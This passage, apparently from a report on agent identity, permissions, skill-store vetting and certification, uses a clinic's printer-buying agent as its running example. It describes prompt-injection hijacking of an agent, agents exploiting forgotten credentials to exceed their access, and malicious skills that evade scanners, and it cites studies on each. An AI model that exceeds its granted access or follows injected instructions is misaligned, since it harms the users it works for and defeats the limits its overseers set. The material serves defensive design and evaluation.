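| Effect if the issuer is offline for an hour | None, unless the permission is due to expire | The agent soon loses its authority until the issuer returns |

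With the longer permission, the mistake stays in force for almost 46 hours after the correction, compared with ten minutes for the shorter one. The shorter permission works only if the issuer checks the current limit at each renewal. A server that automatically renewed the original terms would issue 288 permissions for $20,000.

Ten minutes is still long enough for an agent to close a deal. For a large purchase, the seller could check with the authorisation server at the moment of sale that the permission is still active, which OAuth already allows. Reid and colleagues suggest that the buyer's agent confirm its authority before committing, and that the marketplace add a cooling-off period. A system can also warn everyone concerned when a permission changes, but only if it knows who they are.

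Kasselman and colleagues treat short expiry as an alternative to explicit revocation. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of the same design, notes that most agents run for seconds or minutes, so a short permission often covers the whole job. Reid and colleagues are more sceptical, because some agents run for much longer and short expiry suits them poorly. The two positions are compatible, because frequent renewal is easy for an agent in constant contact with its own company's server but harder in a decentralised system, where no central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential.

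### Valid credentials on bad requests

If every check passes, Northside knows that a particular agent sent the order and that the clinic allowed purchases of this kind, but not whether the agent or its operator behaves well. A swindler can register a company, obtain a genuine credential and cheat under his own name. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the identity layer to learning who is knocking, which does not settle whether to open the door. Evidence of conduct has to come from other sources, such as certificates from independent auditors.

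A hijacked agent is harder to detect because it keeps its credential. If a malicious web page persuades the clinic's agent to buy a worse printer from Northside, the agent signs the order with its usual key, and the signature is valid. The credential identifies the program that sent the request but not the text that influenced it. Narrow permissions limit the damage, because an agent authorized to buy one printer for $400 can waste $400 but cannot empty the clinic's account. These permissions work only if the agent cannot get around them, and NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials or exploit weaknesses to gain more access than anyone intended.

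NIST cautions against relying too heavily on asking the user to confirm each important action. Attackers already defeat multi-factor authentication by sending so many login prompts that the victim eventually taps "allow", and an agent that constantly asks for approval gets its user into the same habit. An agent's questions can also be used to obtain passwords. One remedy under development is a "flight plan", a set of planned actions that the user approves once. It reduces the number of prompts, but the user must foresee more when approving the plan.

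Many agents will carry no credential, such as the one at the telecom carrier that looked like an ordinary browser. The second half of Loosemore's "Know Your Agent" approach covers this case by limiting the action regardless of who requests it. A shop might cap the value of orders to a new address, ask for fresh confirmation, and let the customer cancel within a day. These measures protect the office manager from both a thief and a hijacked agent, even if the shop never learns which one placed the order.

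### The missing issuer

All of this depends on Northside trusting whoever issued the credential. Within one company, the issuer is the company itself, and members of a marketplace can agree on an issuer. Reid and colleagues find that open environments have no widely trusted issuer, although the technical standards for decentralised credentials are mature. They compare this to the web before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues HTTPS certificates and helped make secure connections nearly universal. No single party has the standing or funding to do the same for agents.

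Identity and authority are harder to prove for agents than for websites. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a website's domain, which software can do in seconds. An issuer for agents could run the same check, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has proposed a naming service for agents based on domains. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the proposal among responses to a US government request for advice. But control of a domain does not show that the owner is a real office supplier, or that a clinic gave its agent $400 to spend, and checking those facts takes people, documents and money.

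Large platforms could fill part of the gap by vouching for the agents they host. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026) describes a scheme in which a service decides once to trust a platform and then accepts the platform's signed statements about each of its agents, including agents the service has never seen. The proposal covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so it would not prove that the clinic authorised a purchase. It also does not help people who run agents on their own computers. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform has no incentive to issue identities to agents it does not control. If shops began to require a platform's credential, even honest self-hosted agents could lose access.

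### The standards after IETF 127

Standards bodies have received many proposals. According to the minutes of a June 2026 IETF OAuth meeting, a search with Claude found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months (IETF, 2026). Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation, and participants wondered whether to combine some of them or whether it was too early. Because anyone may submit a draft, the number reflects interest more than progress.

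*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has advanced furthest of the broad proposals. A June version added authors from OpenAI, Okta and Ping Identity. By the time *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) appeared, the WIMSE group had adopted the proposal under the name AIMS, for AI Identity Management System. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on it, not that the IETF has approved it as a standard. Two competing proposals are both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth.

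The AIMS draft introduces no protocol of its own, which makes it easier to adopt but attracts criticism. At the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) in June, Yaron Sheffer said it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and asked where WIMSE ends and OAuth begins. In July, another participant objected that it confused definitions, and a third doubted that every agent is a workload. The underlying WIMSE documents on credentials and signed messages were also unfinished in July, although two were targeted for completion by the November meeting.

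Web Bot Auth is at an earlier stage. The IETF's July agenda (2026) gave equal time to a draft on signed requests and an anonymous alternative, both still the work of individuals. WIMSE is developing its own way to sign web requests, and Sheffer confirmed in July that it was not aligned with Web Bot Auth. An agent that uses both company systems and public websites may therefore have to support two methods for much the same job.

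NIST plans a project to show companies how to use such standards to prove agents' identity and authority, not to write new ones. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), appeared in February and was open for comment until April. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session in November. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second article in NIST's series, followed in October. NIST summarises the comments on the project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), and still invites more on a rolling basis. Its general advice, which companies can follow now, is to give each agent its own identity, keep permissions short-lived and narrow, and stop sharing passwords.

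### Privacy and traceability

Better credentials for agents make their users easier to track. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that receives those instructions learns much more about the person than it would from an ordinary visit to its website. Flanagan worries mainly that services will be able to link a person's activities across different parts of life, because the information that establishes trust in an agent may also identify its user.

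She also accepts the best reason for traceability: if an agent exceeds its budget or discloses a secret, someone has to work out who was involved, what authority they had and what they did. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) sets out AUDIT, a separate IETF proposal that would link records of this along a whole chain of agents, though more complete records also reveal more about the person at the start of the chain.

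Part of the conflict disappears if each party receives only the information it needs. Northside has to know that somebody with authority approved the order, but it does not need the office manager's name. Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential reveal only the facts that the receiver needs. In one common method, the issuer signs a separate digest for each fact, so the receiver can check the revealed facts against the signed digests but learns nothing useful about the others. Flanagan (2026), who co-chairs an IETF group called SPICE, writes in *SPICE* that the group is working on credential formats and selective disclosure.

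The printer purchase shows why a business might want this too. A permission for "up to $400" reveals the clinic's maximum price to Northside, and Zhu and colleagues found that sellers' agents exploited this kind of information. The clinic could hide the figure, but Northside still has to know that $389 is within the limit. Reid and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that can prove a claim such as "sufficient funds" without revealing the balance. More simply, the agent could negotiate first and then obtain a permission for exactly $389.

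Selective disclosure does not prevent all tracking. If the agent shows the same credential to a pharmacy and a recruitment agency, the two can compare signatures and discover that they share a customer, even if neither knows the customer's name. Using a new credential for each transaction would prevent this, but would add some overhead. The issuer can also track users. If every shop asks the authorisation server whether a permission is still active, the server ends up with a list of where its users shop.

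*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a website separate wanted visits from unwanted ones, and limit how many it accepts, without linking a request to a particular sender. That would suit an agent that only reads reviews or compares prices, as most do, but Northside has to know whom to bill and where to send the printer when an agent places the final order. A sensible rule would let agents browse anonymously and require them to identify an accountable party only when they spend money, sign a contract or change an account.

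## Checks before an agent is listed in a store or registry

A credential can show the clinic which company runs a price-comparison service, but not whether the service is safe or works as described. The clinic cannot examine every service its shopping agent might use, but a store can examine each one before listing it, so that one check serves thousands of customers. How well this protects them depends on what the check can detect and whether the service stays the same afterwards.

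### A common store for agent services

The second of the three problems Wu and colleagues identify is that agent services have no common platform. Without one, the clinic's agent might have to search several catalogues, and might find that one service charges by the month, another by the search and a third by the amount of text it processes.

ColorEcosystem's agent store would list every service in one standard format. Wu and colleagues expect commercial services to charge by the token, the fragment of text used to measure a language model's input and output. The store would give more exposure to services that do well with users, and would also promote good free services to attract open-source developers.

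Token prices are easy to compare but can mislead. At the same price per token, a service that uses three times as many tokens for the same comparison costs three times as much, and its developer has little reason to make it more concise. A price per completed comparison would suit the clinic better.

Many existing catalogues list skills as well as MCP servers. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that an agent loads to learn a task. The agent then follows the instructions using whatever access it already has.

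| Catalogue | What it offers | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Store and Coze | Agents that developers build on the platform, using one or a few base models | Developers cannot bring a specialised model of their own |
| MuleRun | Agents that run in a virtual machine supplied by the platform | The agent stays away from the user's own device |
| Proposed agent store | Services from any compliant developer, with any model, running on the user's device | Wide choice, but a harmful service runs close to the user's files |
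| Public MCP registry | Tool servers that anyone can publish under a name | Wide choice with little vetting |
| ClawHub | Skills that the catalogue hosts itself | The catalogue controls the files it distributes |
| Skills.sh | Links to skills in outside code repositories | A skill can change or vanish without any action by the catalogue |

Wu and colleagues are too optimistic when they describe running services on the user's own device as free of risk, provided that the store manages them in a standard way. A harmful service on the office manager's computer may be able to reach the clinic's files, whereas a virtual machine limits the damage when a check fails. The proposed store would therefore depend more on its admission check than MuleRun does.

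### The steps of an admission check

If the developer of the comparison service submitted it to a store with a thorough check, the store would work through eight steps, and the last two would continue after listing.

| Step | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Someone posing as an established company | A swindler who uses his own name |
| Documentation | Missing contact details, or access that does not fit the stated purpose | A plausible but false description |
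| Automated scan | Known malware and familiar attack patterns | New attacks, and harmful acts that resemble ordinary ones |
| Test in isolation | Theft or unexplained network traffic during the test | Behaviour that the test does not trigger |
| Human review | Harm that depends on context | Cases on which reviewers disagree, or that they have no time to read |
| Signed release | A file that someone altered after approval | Harm in the approved file, or changes on a remote server |
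| Monitoring of updates | New versions and changed addresses | Changes that the store's records do not cover |
| Withdrawal | Further installations of a harmful service | Copies that users already have |

Checking the publisher's identity is the easiest step to automate. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a registry that first requires the publisher to prove control of an internet domain. The registry then ties the publisher's identity and public key to a particular version of the agent.

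Documentation would be more useful if it were enforced. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Authors can list the tools a skill will use, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header did so, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. Phone app developers have tended to request too many permissions, because an app cannot use a permission it has not requested. A skill's list, by contrast, restricts nothing, and in at least one major agent it only removes the prompts that would otherwise ask the user to confirm each use of a tool.

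It can be hard to find out which checks a store performs. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) describe a process in which ClawHub scans each skill, reaches a verdict and writes a summary card before publication. Several of them work for the OpenClaw Foundation, and ClawHub is its registry. Pandey and colleagues read ClawHub's published documentation and found no mention of a mandatory review before publication. A customer could reasonably be unsure which checks a ClawHub listing has passed.

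### How often scanners are wrong

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Public catalogues used four of the scanners. Some applied fixed rules, such as a search for commands that read passwords, while others had a language model read the skill and judge its purpose.

Skill-vetter performed best overall, but no catalogue used it. With the small model Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. Cisco's skill-scanner, the best of those in use, missed 4.9% but wrongly flagged 17.8%. ClawHub's own rule-based engine never flagged a harmless skill but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

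Spending more did not reliably help. Running skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6 raised the cost per skill from about a tenth of a cent to 51 cents. It caught only slightly more of the malicious skills, and the share of harmless skills it flagged rose from 6% to 31%.

Many false alarms occurred because a scanner flagged a sensitive action without checking its purpose. For example, a scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent its access key to the company that had issued the key, which is how logging in normally works. Fixed rules also missed many attacks written in plain language. On one collection of such attacks, skill-scanner caught 7.5% with rules alone and 96.8% with the help of a language model. The language models, however, often detected a threat and then classified it as minor or harmless.

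Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious listings are rare. Suppose a store has 100,000 listings, of which 1% are malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It catches 950 of the 1,000 malicious listings and misses 50. It also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only about a third of the 2,930 flagged listings are malicious. In general, the malicious share of flagged listings is

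*S* = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of all listings that are malicious, *c* is the share of malicious listings that the scanner catches, and *f* is the share of harmless listings that it wrongly flags.

The 2% in this example is generous. The same store would get these results with the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured:

| Scanner | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Malicious share of flagged listings |
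|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical scanner | 950 | 50 | 1,980 | 32% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 930 | 70 | about 6,200 | 13% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 951 | 49 | about 17,600 | 5% |
| ClawHub's rule-based engine | 74 | 926 | 0 | 100% |

The zero in the last row is uncertain because a scanner with no false alarms in 591 tries could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5%, or roughly 500 false alarms at this scale. The other rows are also approximate because most of the test skills were artificial and the scanners generally did worse on skills from real catalogues.

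A store could run several scanners, but it would have to decide what to do when they disagree. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one flagged 52.8% of them, while all three flagged only 0.69%. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 73% of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for excessive access and misleading descriptions, flagged 7% of them. A store that blocked every skill flagged by any scanner would reject more than half of the skills, but if it required all three to agree, it would let most of the malicious ones through. ClawHub's final verdicts also came from a language model, so they are not a reliable standard for judging the scanners' accuracy.

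A scanner's approval does not guarantee that a skill is safe either. In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a fake skill that was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. Every scanner the firm tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked it safe, according to Constantin's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026). By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. One test is not enough to estimate a scanner's error rate, but if AIR's count is roughly right, a few dozen malicious skills that scanners miss could do a great deal of harm.

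### What isolation and human review add

A test in isolation runs a service on a sealed-off machine and records what it does. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, scanned 98,380 skills from two registries and picked out 4,287 as suspicious. They ran each of these in isolation for up to 60 seconds, on a machine stocked with fake passwords, to see whether the skill would steal them. The tests flagged 762 skills, and two researchers reviewed those and confirmed 157 as malicious.

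Isolated tests miss any behaviour they do not trigger. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of the skills could run system commands, but saw only about one in twelve do so during a test. One group of skills included a setup program that changed the agent's permanent settings, but the tests never ran it because the skills' instructions did not mention it.

Testing one tool at a time also misses harm that arises when an agent combines several. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends messages may each be harmless, but together they can leak a patient list. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) analysed 10,121 MCP servers for such combinations, which made up 31% of the 27,123 possible flaws it reported. In a sample checked by hand, 19 of 20 reported combinations were real. A store cannot test every combination, so it has to leave some of this testing to the company that assembles the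 tools.

Human reviewers can judge context, but their time is limited. If each of the 2,930 flagged listings in the hypothetical store took half an hour to review, one person would need about 37 working weeks. Reviewers also disagree. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), people examined 359 skills that a scanner had flagged. They judged 131 to be malicious, 80 to be security tools that could be used for good or harm, and 27 to be harmless. They could not agree on the remaining 121.

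Yang and colleagues later reviewed the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had labelled malicious, and agreed that only 95 were. They considered 34 harmless and the rest risky or unclear. The registries had already removed all 157. If the second review was right, the registries removed 34 harmless skills even after a scan, an isolated test and a check by two human reviewers.

Checking the project a skill comes from can help reviewers decide whether the skill is harmful. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reported that ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills, compared with 23% at Skills.sh and 6% at SkillsDirectory. The researchers then checked whether the skills in 2,887 high-risk cases fitted the documentation and code of their projects, and only 15 still looked suspicious. This suggests that most of the alarms were false, although an attacker can write a convincing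 project around a harmful skill.

### Malicious and vulnerable listings in public registries

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary mainly with how much proof researchers required. In *MalSkills* (2026), a scanner flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and people confirmed that 400 of those 620 were malicious.

| Source | Skills searched | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 131, after human review | 0.10% |
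| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157, after isolated tests and human review | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400, after human review | 0.27% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206, by automated verdict | 0.31% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 338 malicious or suspicious, by automated verdict | 5.4% |

The first three figures are probably too low, because people reviewed only what a scanner had already flagged. About a third of the threats in the last row were openly labelled as hacking tools. The share of malicious listings in a registry can also be much higher for a short time. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub (12%), during a campaign that came to light in February 2026.

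The hypothetical store's 1% lies between these extremes. If 0.16% of listings were malicious, the same scanner would catch 152 of them and raise almost 2,000 false alarms, so only 7% of flagged listings would be malicious.

Careless flaws are more common than malice. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found a serious weakness in 11.1% of them. After checking a sample by hand for false alarms, he lowered the estimate to about 7.6%, but this correction is rough because one person did all the checking. The most common weakness was accepting connections without a login.

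These figures all concern skills and tools, which a store can usually open and read. A complete agent service running on its operator's own servers would be harder to check, because the store sees only the service's answers.

### Tools that AI helped to write

The number of tools that need checking is growing quickly, partly because agents now help write them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, looked for signs of AI help in the first month of each new public MCP server. The share of servers with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, while the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000.

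A server counted as AI-assisted if its project had a single sign of a coding agent, such as a credit in its history or a settings file. The measure therefore includes servers that people wrote mostly by themselves and misses those whose developers removed the traces. It does not show that AI-assisted tools are less safe than others.

Stores can no longer rely on the effort of writing a tool to limit submissions, because AI makes tools easier to write. Authors who use AI may also be unable to tell a reviewer why their code does something. Scanning a listing with a small model costs a fraction of a cent, so scanning can keep up with submissions, but human review cannot grow at the same rate. Stein also notes that agents may come to write tools on the spot for a single task, and these would never pass through a store.

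### Why an approved service can change

Approval applies to a service as it was on the day of the check. Later, for example, the comparison service's developer may publish a new version, its operator may alter the software on a remote server, a component from another author may change, or someone else may take over the account or address behind the listing.

Signed releases address part of this. The store signs a digest of the exact files it approved, and the user's software rejects files that do not match. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposal for an agent registry, notes that Maven Central, a long-established catalogue of software components, requires a signature on every item. At ClawHub, signing was still a proposal in June 2026.

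A signature on a skill does not cover the components it fetches when it runs. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that used outside components, 99% left the exact version of at least one unspecified. Such a skill can later behave differently even though its own files still match the signature.

Remote services are even harder to check, because the customer never receives the files. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the MCP registry and found that 40.6% had changed a description or destination while the names in their entries stayed the same. Many of these changes were presumably harmless rewording. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol does not alert users who have already installed them. The registry also keeps no record of what each server's tools do, so it cannot detect when those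 tools change.

Checking a tool's behaviour directly can reveal changes that its server's version number does not show. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a method that sends a tool the same questions at intervals and compares the answers. Over 77 days, seven tools across 16 servers began to answer differently, although no server's version number changed. Nobody established whether the changes were attacks or ordinary updates. In an experiment with servers that had turned bad, the method reduced the share of wrong values reaching the agent from 6.3% to 1.7%.

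Neglect can also allow outsiders to change a listed skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned code repositories that outsiders could have taken over while catalogues still linked to them. These repositories affected 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installations.

A store that rechecks only the listings that have changed before will miss too many later changes, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked MCP listings for 89 days. The paper recommends tying each approval to the exact text of the listing, so that any edit cancels the approval, and also rechecking the whole registry at intervals. This would be a lot of work, since *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had changed or retired 54.6% of the tools in its original sample by the latest version. Honest developers might also put off security fixes to avoid waiting for approval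 again.

### Withdrawal

Once a store knows that a service is harmful, it can remove the listing quickly, as the registries did with the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues identified, but this does not remove copies that people have already installed. *AgentHub* notes that app stores can disable a malicious app remotely. Installing a skill, however, usually means copying a folder, and the catalogue may have no further contact with that copy. For remote services, *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* proposes that the software that looks up agents check each one's current status and leave out those that a registry has withdrawn. This protects only customers whose software checks again before each use.

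Withdrawing one listing at a time is also a poor defence against someone who publishes hundreds. A single actor was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. When a store withdraws a listing, it should therefore review everything else from the same publisher. Verified identity is most useful here because it makes it harder for the publisher to return under a new name.

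### The power of a central store

A store's operator can use checks meant to keep out criminals to keep out competitors as well. If customers' agents used only one store, its operator could reject a rival on vague security grounds, rank its own services first or charge high commissions. Wu and colleagues, some of whom work for the device manufacturer OPPO, propose that device manufacturers run such stores. Mistaken rejections would also do more harm if there were only one store. In the hypothetical store, 1,980 harmless listings would fail the scan, and their developers would have no other store to list them in.

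Having several registries under common rules would limit the power of any one of them. A developer rejected by one registry could apply to another, and search software would cover them all. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes a network of this kind, which would also separate registering agents from showing them to customers. For example, a search service with permission to show manufacturing agents would need separate permission to show medical ones. However, a central platform could still exclude a developer from the whole network. According to *OpenAgenet* (2026), which documents the system, a local registrar checks each application, but a single root platform decides whether to publish the agent.

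Competition between registries may also weaken the checks, because malicious developers will go wherever admission is easiest. *MalSkills* reports confirmed malicious skills in all seven registries it searched, including three with their own security checks. A shared minimum standard and a shared list of withdrawn services would help, but someone would have to maintain both.

Public records can limit abuse of the power to admit or reject agents without weakening the checks. A store could enter every decision in a transparency log, a public record designed so that nobody can delete or rewrite an entry unnoticed. A rejected developer could then compare its case with those the store approved. The log would not reverse an unfair decision, so the store would also need to give reasons and let the developer appeal to someone outside the store.

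A store can also give up some power by warning about doubtful services instead of banning them. It might ban only clear malware and, for every other service, show what it can access and which scanners flagged it. The clinic could then refuse any service that can read its passwords, while a software company might accept one. This suits organisations that have someone to read the warnings, but it helps private users less because they may approve whatever their agent suggests. They would also still depend on the store's judgement unless an independent body did the checking.

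## Third-party audits and certificates

A store gains from every service it lists, so it may be tempted to admit a doubtful one. An independent auditor can instead examine the comparison service and issue a certificate of conformity, a statement that the service met certain requirements at the time. The clinic could use this certificate in any store or when dealing with the service directly. How much the clinic should trust the certificate depends on what the auditor tested and who paid for the audit.

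### The contents of a certificate

The clinic would learn almost nothing from a badge with the words "certified AI agent". A useful certificate for the comparison service would contain at least these entries:

| Entry | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | A named auditing firm | The developer may have examined its own product |
| Subject | The comparison agent, with its search tool and price database | The auditor may have examined a different agent from the same company |
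| Version | Release 4.2, with a named model and set of instructions | The operator could replace the model and keep the certificate |
| Requirements | A dated edition of a published standard | The clinic could not tell whether anyone tested for paid rankings |
| Period | Examined in March 2026, valid until March 2027 | A five-year-old result would look current |

The auditor can issue the certificate as a signed credential tied to the agent's public key, but the key would stay the same if the operator switched models.

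An auditor can also examine the company instead of the agent, and the results answer different questions.

| Subject of the certificate | What the auditor examines | What the clinic still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | How one version behaves in tests, and what limits its operator has set | Whether the operator will keep running that version |
| The operator | Whether the company protects its servers and its customers' data | Whether its agent ranks printers honestly |
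| The operator's management system | Whether the company assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses risks and corrects faults | Whether any particular agent works well |

A company with excellent procedures can still run a poor comparison agent, though it should find and fix the faults sooner than a careless company.

### ColorEcosystem's four audits

Wu and colleagues propose an ecosystem in which everyone must be audited. Developers must pass two audits before publishing a service, and users must pass two audits before invoking a service.

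| Audit | Applies to | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Developers | Accidental flaws, and viruses or hidden access that a developer planted |
| Information | Developers | Missing instructions, or no way for users to contact the developer |
| Behaviour | Users | Use of a harmless service to hurt other users or the company |
| Content | Users | Defamatory, discriminatory, violent, pornographic or otherwise offensive output |

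Wu and colleagues want authoritative third parties with "notarization power" to conduct the audits. A notary officially confirms a fact so that others can rely on it without checking it themselves. The blueprint does not specify which law would give an auditor this power, or whether the auditor would have to compensate people who relied on a mistaken approval.

The information audit is the most practical of the four audits because an auditor can read the instructions and test the contact address. The security audit would face the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms as a store's automated scans.

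The audits of users have a more basic problem, because they are supposed to happen before a user invokes a service, but the content audit covers material the service has not yet produced. An auditor could instead inspect each request and hold back each result for approval, but this would be slow and expensive. It could also judge users by their past conduct, but this would not work for new users.

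Even accurate audits would disrupt ordinary work at this scale. If the behaviour and content audits each wrongly refused 1% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, a clinic that makes 100 requests a day would have about two of them refused. One might be a batch of appointment reminders that resembled spam.

The content audit would also restrict lawful speech. A dentist's notes on a facial injury describe violence, and a customer's harsh but accurate review of a printer shop could look defamatory. Whether a statement is defamatory often depends on whether it is true, and an auditor may not be able to check that in the seconds before publication. The term "offensive" is even vaguer, and much offensive speech is legal. Wu and colleagues describe no way to appeal a failed request. A narrower audit could block only material that is clearly illegal where the user lives and leave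 disputed cases to courts.

To apply these rules, the auditor would need to see what people ask their agents to do. For the clinic, this could include patients' names and treatments. If one auditor handled requests from many services, it would have a detailed record of each user's life. Running the checks on the user's device and sending the auditor only the result could reduce this exposure, but a malicious user might tamper with the software.

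A single auditor would also be more powerful than a single store, because it could stop a person from using any agent service, not just exclude a developer. A government could use that power to silence critics, or a company could use it to punish customers who complained. Separate bodies for developers and users would reduce the risk, as would limiting sanctions to the service that someone had misused.

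### An alliance of manufacturers

Wu and colleagues propose, as an interim step, a manufacturers' alliance in the form of a "decentralized alliance chain". This probably means a blockchain, a shared record that each member keeps a copy of, that only known companies can join. Manufacturers could enter their audit results there, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same audit for every brand of phone.

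This is more feasible than a new central authority, because manufacturers already run app stores and employ people to examine software. However, a shared record preserves the members' decisions without ensuring that they are correct, and the blueprint leaves open how members would settle disagreements.

If the voting rule required only one approval out of five, malicious developers would apply to the most lenient manufacturer. If it required all five, any manufacturer could veto a competitor's service. Requiring three would limit both problems, although manufacturers with a common commercial interest could still act together against an outsider. Sharing records of users would create a further privacy risk, so the alliance should probably begin with the audits of developers and leave out the other two.

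### Certificates that leave the choice to the counterparty

Certification can also work without giving anyone the power to block agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes tools for making, checking and revoking certificates. Counterparties could use these certificates to decide for themselves whether to deal with an agent. A clinic, for example, might require a certificate before sharing patient data with an agent, but not before asking it for the price of a printer.

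The certificates Chan and colleagues have in mind make specific claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has, how capable it is after any later modifications, or whether it deletes sensitive information after use. They argue that such claims could make cooperation safer and reward developers for building better agents. An auditor might also certify after an incident that somebody had hijacked an agent by prompt injection, which could support a request to reverse a purchase.

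One proposal would limit certificates to claims that someone can feasibly establish. Nobody can currently guarantee that a general-purpose agent will never break a safety rule, so a certificate that implied otherwise would create false confidence. Some other claims can be checked, but only intrusively. For example, to confirm that an agent has never dealt with a particular counterparty, an auditor might have to read all the agent's records.

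Counterparties can sometimes check the work themselves instead of relying on a certificate. Chan and colleagues give the example of a buyer testing code written by an agent. The clinic can compare a quoted price with prices at two other shops, but it cannot easily check whether a service deleted a patient's address. Certificates are most useful for claims that counterparties cannot easily check, which are often also the hardest for an auditor to verify.

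This approach avoids a central body that can silence users, but it depends on counterparties reading certificates and on certifiers doing their work. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, which sold privacy certificates to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies but often carried out no check. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that websites with the company's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

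A dishonest website may gain more from a seal than a well-known honest one does, and so have more reason to apply. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose 20% of 1,000 honest services and 60% of 100 dishonest ones apply for a certificate. Dishonest services would then make up about 9% of all services but 23% of applicants.

| Certifier's check | Honest services certified | Dishonest services certified | Dishonest share with a certificate | Dishonest share without one |
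|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects nobody | 200 | 60 | 23% | 5% |
| Rejects 90% of dishonest applicants and no honest ones | 200 | 6 | 3% | 11% |

If the certifier does no real checking, a customer in this example would do better to avoid certified services. Strict checking would make certified services the better choice, but customers see the same seal in both cases.

### AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001

Two certification schemes are already in use. AIUC-1 certifies particular AI agents, while ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers the system a company uses to manage its AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which created AIUC-1, emerged in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification (Fortune, 2025).

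| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Agents that the applicant selects | The applicant's management of AI |
| Who approves auditors | AIUC | Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States |
| Main evidence | Attack tests, documents and safeguards | Documents, followed by evidence that the procedures work in practice |
| Frequency | Annual audit, with technical tests every quarter | Certificate for three years, with an audit every year |
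| Who hires and pays the auditor | The applicant | The applicant |

The security specialist Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 AIUC-1 controls, divided among safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Schellman, the first authorised auditor, describes the certification process in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) and says it usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps and helps the applicant close them. It then tests the agent for problems such as invented facts, prompt injection, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. Finally, the auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

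AIUC reviews the standard every quarter and added controls for voice agents in January 2026, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). A customer therefore needs to know which edition an auditor used.

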